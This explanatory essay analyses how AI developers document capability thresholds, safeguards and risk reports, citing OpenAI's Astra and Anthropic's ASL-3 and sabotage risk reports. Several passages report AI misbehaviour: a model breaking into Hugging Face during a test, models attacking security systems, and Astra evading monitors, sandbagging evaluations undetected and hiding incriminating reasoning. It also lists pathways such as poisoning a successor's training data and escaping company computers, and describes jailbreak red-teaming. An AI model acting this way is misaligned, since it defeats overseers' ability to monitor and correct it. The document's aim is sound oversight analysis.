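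The 2023 framework called for worst-case testing after mitigations as well as before, so testers could have included jailbreaks. But reviewers would still have had only one rating for judging the safeguards. In any case, the SAG had avoided relying on the second column for o1.

The first reason is true for OpenAI's own decisions. The same rules applied after a model moved from low to medium, and *GPT-4o system card* had already criticized the medium thresholds on the grounds that they "don't matter at all".

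The case for keeping the lower levels is that they let outsiders follow rising risk before a model became dangerous enough to trigger a rule. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, writing that monitoring gradations of risk would help it get ahead of escalating threats. In the two 2024 scorecards, for example, the overall rating stayed at medium between GPT-4o and o1, but the CBRN rating rose from low to medium, and readers could see this without understanding the biology tests. The 2025 format would have shown only that both models were below High.

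The lower levels also stop being useful once every new model is rated medium, because they no longer distinguish between models. The test scores in system cards contain more detail, but readers need the indicative thresholds to interpret them, and developers don't always publish those. OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second column but a weaker one to drop the lower levels, which would have taken little effort to keep. Publishing each score with its indicative threshold would warn outsiders better than either format.

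The range below High still exists, although it has no name. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) describes version 2 as encouraging the deployment of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. "Permitting" would be more accurate, since the framework merely allows the SAG to recommend no further action when a model is below High.

OpenAI changed the categories at the same time. To qualify for close tracking, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with existing tools, and its harm has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and now handles it through usage policies and misuse investigations. Persuasion had been the only category in which GPT-4o scored above low. Nuclear and radiological threats, along with most of model autonomy, became "research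 categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. The rest of autonomy, self-improvement, became a tracked category. OpenAI also removed the row for unknown unknowns.

### How developers state levels now

The three largest Western developers now each use a pair of terms, but divide the risks differently.

| Developer | Terms | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | A greater risk of an existing kind of severe harm, or a new kind of threat |
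| Anthropic, for chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 and CB-2 | Known weapons, or novel ones |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and critical capability levels | Significant harm, or severe harm |

**OpenAI** rates a model High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row.

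The consequences of a High rating also depend on the category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, along with security controls. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

OpenAI can apply its High safeguards to a model without having shown that the model meets the High threshold. In July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The company did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's framework calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

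Treating a model as High as a precaution is sensible when a conclusive test would take months and the safeguards are ready. But if the model's successor really crosses the threshold, both have the same public label, and outsiders may never learn when that happened. Safeguards that were enough for the borderline model may also be too weak for a successor far above the threshold.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic used the label CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI's biology category has a similar division between High and Critical.

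Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added tracked levels below the critical ones for CBRN, AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind so far has none for cybersecurity or harmful manipulation.

Tracked levels sit below the main threshold, as OpenAI's old "medium" did, but a model that reaches one needs an assessment of residual risk. The company must find that risk acceptable before releasing the model externally. A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case.

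The terms in the table can mean different things at different developers. OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "critical" levels both concern severe harm, so a model at a "critical" level for Google DeepMind may only be "High" for OpenAI.

### What readers can't see from a level

A risk level doesn't show how sure the testers were. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September. It could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because small improvements to the scaffold had raised performance a lot and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR believed the models could do more than its results showed if they had more computing power or a little fine-tuning. OpenAI included all this in the system card, but in the scorecard it rated the o1 models "low" in autonomy without qualification.

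Readers also can't see how close a model is to the threshold between risk levels. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips changed opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as human conversations. OpenAI rated the voice version's persuasion risk as low, while a medium rating meant persuasiveness "comparable" to that of typical human content. Someone could reasonably call 78% comparable, and the text of the *GPT-4o System Card* doesn't give the threshold OpenAI used.

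Sometimes the threshold for a risk level is unclear, so two careful reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold in biology refers to help for "novices", which could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Finally, a level may be measured or assumed. The SAG assumed o1's post-mitigation ratings, for example, and ChatGPT agent's High label was a precaution. A few sentences beside the level can address most of these problems. For an invented model, they might read: "We are treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It met two of our four indicative thresholds and came within five points of a third. Outside testers had six days and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. We have applied the High safeguards while further tests continue." If those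 tests later confirm that the model is High, the company should announce it, because the label will stay the same and won't show readers that anything has been confirmed.

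## Writing the safeguards report

Once a capability report finds that a model may have reached a threshold, the developer has to write a safeguards report. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework asks for four things:

- the ways in which the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, each matched to safeguards and security controls;
- details of how well those safeguards work;
- an assessment of the residual risk;
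- any notable limitations of this information.

OpenAI expects most launches to need few new safeguards or tests, because it can reuse earlier ones. The writer still has to explain why the earlier evidence applies to the new model. For example, a filter that stopped misuse of a chatbot may not stop misuse of an agent that works for hours with its own tools.

### Mapping the routes to severe harm

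The writer starts with the threat model and asks how the harm could happen in this deployment. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious users who get the model to help them and a misaligned model that causes the harm by itself. Someone could also steal the model, so the report has to cover security controls too.

For each route, the writer lists the safeguards that block it, a way to measure how well each one works, and an "efficacy threshold", the result the safeguard has to achieve. Staff should set the efficacy threshold before testing, as they do with indicative thresholds.

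The map also needs to show where each safeguard is active, because an entry that lists only "monitoring" would hide gaps in what is monitored. After retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products in July 2026 would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But the model broke in during a test, where those safeguards were not active. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

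OpenAI's framework also calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This requirement appears in a table as the response to long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Readers could take it to apply to every such model or only to those with that ability. A writer should state which reading the company uses.

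A developer's commitments can also have legal consequences. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A violation could cost the company millions of dollars.

### The claims a report can rest on

The writer has to show that each plausible known route to severe harm is covered by at least one claim. OpenAI gives three possible claims about malicious users, and the table lists one kind of evidence for each.

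| Claim | What the writer has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Red-teaming that records how often attackers succeed with a given amount of effort |
| Usage monitoring | The developer stops or catches users who do get help before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | The monitoring team's past detection and response times |
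| Trust-based access | The people who get access won't use it to cause severe harm | A gradual release to wider groups, with close monitoring for abuse |

The effort put into testing robustness matters as much as the result. A statement that red-teamers found no jailbreak means little unless the report includes how many people tried, for how long and how skilled they were.

Usage monitoring only works if the developer reacts faster than the harm unfolds. OpenAI set up a monitoring system for its own research in August 2026 and aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour after it is detected. That is short compared with the weeks it takes to make a biological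 weapon, but an agent could finish a cyberattack in that time.

Trust-based access has the weakest evidence. OpenAI's appendix lists gradual release both as a safeguard and as the way to test it. If the first thousand vetted customers do nothing wrong, that shows the vetting keeps out common abuse, but it is little evidence that the vetting would keep out the one customer in a million who wants to cause a catastrophe.

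OpenAI gives five claims for a misaligned model.

| Claim | What the writer has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harmful task alone | Tests of long tasks without human direction |
| Value alignment | The model avoids harmful actions in new situations, even without instructions | Red-teaming with situations designed to bring out harmful or deceptive behaviour |
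| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and these rule out the routes to harm | Large-scale tests in realistic settings |
| System oversight | Human and AI overseers detect and stop harmful actions | Red-teamers play or train a hostile agent and count how often monitors catch it |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | "Canary" tests of whether the model can break a simpler, weaker version of the controls |

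Some of these claims become hard to defend as models improve. After Astra was designated Critical, for example, a report could hardly argue that the model lacks autonomous capability.

The two alignment claims depend on how the model behaved in tests, but a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Oversight and architecture can still protect people if alignment has failed. OpenAI's rules allow one claim to be enough for a route, but if a report relies on alignment alone and the tests were misleading, no protection is left.

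### When two filters fail together

Most developers use several layers of protection, and it is easy to overestimate their combined effect. Suppose a developer has two filters, each of which misses 5% of harmful requests in tests. Of 10,000 harmful requests, the first filter lets 500 through. The number that also get past the second filter depends on how often it misses those 500.

| Share of the 500 that the second filter misses | Requests that get past both filters |
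|---|---|
| 5% (the failures are independent) | 25 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 100% (both filters have the same blind spots) | 500 |

Each filter's own test result is 5% in every row, so readers can't tell from these two results alone whether 25 or 500 requests get through. The writer has to establish how often the second filter misses requests that the first missed, which testers can measure by running those 500 requests through the second filter. The report should also explain why the filters would fail on different requests, for example because one checks the text and the other checks the account's history.

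The true number could still be higher than 500, because the 5% is an average over a set of test requests and attackers repeat whatever works. If one jailbreak defeats both filters every time, anyone who uses it can get all their requests through. The report therefore also needs results from red-teamers who attack the whole system at once.

Attackers can retry. If 25 in 10,000 requests get through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can prevent this by blocking the account early enough, so the robustness claim partly depends on the monitoring claim.

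### Writing the residual risk and the limitations

To assess residual risk, the writer describes, for each route on the map, what could still happen, how likely it is and which assumptions this estimate depends on. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't set a numerical limit. The SAG judges whether the safeguards meet this requirement.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) justifies omitting an overall number on the grounds that nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons from which to calculate one. A writer can still give numbers for parts of the argument, such as the share of requests that get through, the hours it takes to find a jailbreak and the days it takes to fix one. "Between 25 and 500 in 10,000 harmful requests get through" is much more useful to a reviewer than "the residual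 risk is low".

The report should say whether each limitation makes the safeguards look better or worse than they are. For example, instead of writing only "We tested an earlier version of the filter", a developer could write "We tested an earlier and larger version of the filter, so the current one may be easier to break".

The report should also describe the problems safeguards cause for legitimate users, because those problems create pressure to loosen the safeguards after launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce these interruptions. Pre-launch evidence applies only to the stricter settings, so looser settings need new tests.

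Finally, the writer should name the events that would make the report out of date. Anthropic listed several, including changes in its threat models, jailbreaks becoming public, and signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than its bug bounty pays for them. If such a change could weaken the report's argument, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has 30 days to investigate and correct the problem.

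### Anthropic's ASL-3 reports

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment standards in its policy at the time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this was a precaution. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It published this overview with a redacted version of its full safeguards report.

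The policy required measures that would make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that a stricter reader might demand protection against unlikely paths too, or safeguards that work every time. Anthropic's explanation of its interpretation is helpful, but Anthropic was interpreting a standard it had to meet itself. A reviewer should therefore judge the interpretation before looking at the evidence.

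In its threat model, Anthropic expected non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", techniques that work for most questions in a field, and especially on those that leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. Anthropic provisionally excluded from its main analysis threats that need only brief help from the model, but it admitted that someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out later without AI. It kept the details of its threat models internal.

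Anthropic's main protection was a set of real-time classifiers. It used slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards. It also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and monitored black markets. Vetted customers could get exemptions from the real-time classifiers.

In a public red-teaming challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. They each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50.

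Anthropic pointed out that it deployed different classifiers. These were smaller and had to block fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to break. According to Anthropic's overview, they also covered only biological weapons at first, while the challenge was about chemical ones. To connect the old results to the new system, the company tested the new system and an older one on jailbreaks from an earlier bug bounty. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, and the older one, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1%. This supports the claim that the new classifiers are at least as good against known attacks, but attackers will look for new ones.

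In another automated test, the new system blocked 99.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. The attempts were all variations on 25 questions, so the number of independent tests was much smaller than 10,000.

Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks usually make answers worse. It scored the answers for relevant detail and wrote that an unrestricted model's scores were "consistently much higher" than those from jailbreaks. But on one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on once their answers were good enough to pass. Their scores therefore don't show how good a jailbroken answer could be.

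The first jailbreak may take 50 hours to find, but anyone can copy it once it is public, so it matters how quickly a developer can repair its safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks and tested it on later ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could take days. False positives on one set of biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

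**The residual risk.** Anthropic went through seven ways in which someone might still get help.

| Route | Anthropic's main argument | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | Hard to find, and Anthropic notices and fixes it quickly | Available on one day in 5 to 10, or less |
| A jailbreak that the attacker finds alone | Other people would probably find and report it first | Unlikely |
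| A jailbreak from someone else, for example on the black market | The seller and all other buyers would have to keep it secret | Unlikely |
| A trusted customer's exemption | Vetting and monitoring | Unlikely |
| Theft of the model for private use | Security controls | Very difficult for the vast majority of attackers |
| A stolen model that becomes widely available | Security controls, and Anthropic would notice and act | Unlikely |
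| Questions that seem harmless | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this | Unlikely |

The first judgement is unusually specific and means that a public jailbreak could be available for up to about 73 days a year. Anthropic could accept this because it believed an attacker needs help over a long period and because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. If someone can get everything they need in one day, the estimate is much less reassuring. The argument about harmless-looking questions is the weakest, because Anthropic cites what the classifiers are meant to do rather than a test result.

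Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its models, including those by organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It had introduced more than 100 new controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that a second person must approve access to the model weights.

The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, nor did it cover about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic's policy justified this on the grounds that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That explains why the company might tolerate a state using the model privately, but a state could also leak the model to others.

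The standard also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights. An outside attacker might take over such a person's account, so the exclusion could also weaken the protection against criminals. The two-person rule reduces this danger because an attacker would need more than one account.

Red-teaming has a similar limit. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company may one day need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current methods can simulate. Anthropic found government testers useful here. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers were more effective with deeper access to the company's systems, and identified places where its threat models might need more evidence.

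### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

*Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post in which OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in cybersecurity, is much shorter than Anthropic's report. It is a public announcement, not the internal safeguards report, but it covers many of the same topics.

OpenAI based the designation on more than one benchmark. Astra scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known security flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the training data, so it built a new test with 20 newer flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

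The post describes two ways Astra could lead to severe harm, through malicious people using it or through its own unauthorised actions. Unauthorised actions could happen during development as well as after release.

OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers and later investigations to guard against malicious users. It also initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still have to get past the classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how many do, which is the figure needed in the filter example.

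OpenAI relies mainly on training to keep the model from taking unauthorised actions. Monitors also check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. The post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't work out how high Astra's true rate could be.

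Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. *Path to Astra* had presented the monitoring of this reasoning as a safeguard without mentioning that it had become less reliable.

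OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. For example, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if those flags depended on the model's written reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because it revealed less.

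The two layers could also fail together. The monitors are most needed if alignment training has failed, and a misaligned Astra might try to hide its reasoning from them. A safeguards report would therefore need to show how well the monitors work against a model that is trying to evade them. OpenAI's framework similarly requires that the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards still hold if the model turns out to be able or inclined to undermine them.

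On 22 September, after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it added results from the new versions. Anyone who cites the card should give the date of the version they used.

### The rule to halt development

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not published an update when Astra reached that level.

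After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Then on 7 August, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards.

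According to OpenAI, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements by 18 August, but a significant number of other workloads remained on hold, as did its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

There is a reasonable defence of this. The rule applies to models that have reached the threshold, and OpenAI did not formally conclude until 1 September that Astra had reached it. By then it had set requirements for isolation, monitoring and alignment testing, which could count as specifying safeguards. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. A complete halt would also have stopped the training meant to make Astra safer.

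But OpenAI was still building the protections in August while it continued to develop a model that it thought might be Critical. An appendix to the framework lists the security practices that OpenAI requires for the High level. The September posts describe what the company did for Astra but cite no comparable standard for Critical models. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, but outsiders had no standard set in advance to compare them with.

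The rule had some effect, because OpenAI accepted delays and costs it could have avoided by ignoring the framework. But it did not produce the halt that someone reading the framework in 2025 would have expected, and the posts don't show whether OpenAI met the condition for continuing. A developer can avoid this problem by writing the standard for the next level before a model gets close to that level.

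### The marginal risk clause

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that OpenAI's model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI inconvenience legitimate users and prevent little harm.

Before using this clause, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

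- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI writes that the last condition is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". The objection is that it only requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful competitor. If that competitor weakens its safeguards further, OpenAI can weaken its own. Other developers with similar clauses can do the same, and the risk added by each reduction may look small compared with the existing risk.

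A second weak model usually does add risk, because an attacker who fails with one can try the other. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting dangerous help from a competitor's model and a 2% chance from OpenAI's. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with at least one model about 31% of the time. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards until the attacker's chance with its model is 20%, the combined chance rises to 44%. The overall risk would be much higher, so the change should fail the first condition even though OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than the competitor's.

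The clause is easiest to defend when the competitor has published the weights of an equally capable model, since anyone can then use it without safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. If the model runs only on the competitor's servers, the competitor may repair its safeguards a week later, and OpenAI would have lowered its own safeguards for a risk that no longer exists. A safeguards report that relies on the clause should therefore set a date for repeating the comparison. In its September posts on Astra, OpenAI claimed that the safeguards were sufficient in their own right and did not invoke the clause.

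## Risk reports and safety cases

Each capability report or safeguards report covers one model and one planned deployment. That was enough when the main danger was customers misusing a new product. As more of the danger came from other sources, Anthropic, and later OpenAI, moved towards a single argument about total risk.

Much of the claim that a model is safe now depends on its safeguards. Once a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, reviewers need to know whether its safeguards are strong enough for its capabilities. They can't determine this from the capability report or the safeguards report alone.

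A model can also pose risks inside the company before its public release. Anthropic first deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. If the model had sabotaged that work, a report finished just before the public release would have come too late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use safety cases for decisions about internal deployment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework only in some cases extends risk assessment to internal use, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

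Developers also run several models at once. Suppose a company has five models, each with an independent 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year. Each would be under a 2% limit, but the chance that at least one contributes is about 4.9%. Models can affect each other too, for example when one writes training data for its successor.

### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic first tried the new format on a single kind of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might take misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic produced the report as practice for obligations it expected under its policy, and published it with an internal review and one by METR. The report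 relied mostly on evidence from before 20 August and came out on 28 October, 69 days later (Anthropic, 2025).

In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that reached almost the same verdict. The report left out threats in which people who intend harm play a central role, so readers could not use it to judge the risk from terrorists, for example.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) also covered a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Anyone who read only the first version could have overestimated the strength of the evidence for the monitoring.

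### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication.

Anthropic's risk report must cover every model publicly available on the coverage date. It must also cover internal models if their risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This always includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An internal model whose only new danger is its knowledge of weapons doesn't have to be included, which is reasonable as long as staff can't misuse it and nobody steals it.

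For each model in scope, Anthropic has to document:

- how it chose the threat models, and what they are;
- evidence about the model's capabilities and behaviour;
- the mitigations in place and how effective they are;
- the absolute risk left over in each category, and the overall risk;
- whether the benefits justify the risk, and why.

Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes in its mitigations since the last edition, including temporary lapses, and review decisions to use models internally that no earlier report covered. This gives the descriptions of safeguards more weight than they would have in a one-off document, because the company has promised either to keep the safeguards as described or to report where it didn't.

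The company's experts write the draft, and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The public version may contain redactions.

Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and wants to continue partly because competitors would pose similar risks anyway. It must then compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

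Between editions, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

### The February and August 2026 reports

Anthropic has published two risk reports. Both cover the four categories of risk in its policy, but the August report puts the two weapons categories under one heading. The August ratings in the table come from rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report.

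| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less conviction |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Revised upwards, but not above low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

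rud.is describes the rating for automated research as unchanged, but Anthropic's February rating was "very low". If the August rating is "low", it has risen by a step.

Anthropic's February risk report focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. In each category, Anthropic considered both the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company with many careless competitors could add little to the existing risk even if its practices would be dangerous for the whole industry to adopt.

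Anthropic's risk report spends 45 pages on sabotage, 17 on known weapons, seven on novel weapons and only five on automated research, yet it gives automated research the lowest of the four ratings. Anthropic's main reason was that Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks well but was far from able to fully automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion.

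Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons or give novices enough help to do so. The company still gave this category its highest risk rating because the threat is so hard to assess. A model can therefore get a worse rating in a category where it is below the threshold than in one where its skills are more dangerous.

Anthropic weighed the risks against the benefits only briefly. It wrote that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. The result therefore depends heavily on how valuable Anthropic thinks its own existence is.

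Anthropic published the 186-page second edition of its risk report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. It disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which a report limited to released models would have left out. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model that outsiders could use, which was available by invitation only. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

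Anthropic had to correct its February verdict in the category of known weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off for all the contractors who give feedback on its models. According to rud.is, this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

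February's verdict on known weapons therefore rested partly on a safeguard that wasn't running for these users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* rightly calls the correction a downgrade of Anthropic's own safety verdict. The correction is also a good argument for periodic reports. A safeguards report on one product could easily leave out contractors who access the models another way, and without a later edition, Anthropic would have had no obvious place to correct the verdict.

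The verdict on automated research depends largely on how Anthropic defines its threshold. Models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of progress in AI capabilities (not researchers' productivity) doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress equals a ninefold increase in scale per year, double the pace would be an 81-fold increase per year.

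Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic found that AI made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the speed. Because models now score close to the maximum on its best task-based tests, Anthropic has to rely more on estimates of research speed in its argument.

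On 8 July, a week before the coverage date, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold depends on whether AI progress actually speeds up, not on how much AI contributes to it. Suppose progress would slow from 10 units a year to 5 without AI's help, and AI brings it back up to 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not reached because the actual pace is constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a constant pace does not indicate. Still, the company would depend on AI for half its progress, and a reader who sees only "not reached" wouldn't know that. It would help to publish estimates of both the change in the actual pace and AI's contribution to it.

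Reaching the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop either. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company then commits to pursue goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are not hard commitments.

Neither edition has a separate category for cyberattacks. rud.is and thezvi criticise this omission. The August edition supports their criticism, because incidents in which models attacked real computer systems were the main reason for its higher misalignment rating.

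### The misalignment argument step by step

Anthropic's August argument on misalignment is the most formal part of either report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, reconstructs it. Anthropic starts by defining risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after mitigations. It then divides this into three parts:

total risk = risk through eight listed pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

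The eight pathways include holding back effort on safety research, hiding flaws in code for a future misaligned model to use, poisoning a successor's training data, and escaping from the company's computers. Anthropic argues in Claim 7 that the list is complete enough that the risk from other pathways is low. In Claim 8, it argues that few people would have both the motive and the ability to deliberately misalign a model without anyone noticing.

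The risk through the eight pathways comes from three types of misalignment. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that mitigations miss

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present across many situations | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
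| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Probability and harm together are low (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

thezvi points out that these equations are true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure the terms. That is a fair criticism of the equations as a calculation. They are still useful for finding out where people disagree, because someone who thinks the total is too low has to say which term is wrong.

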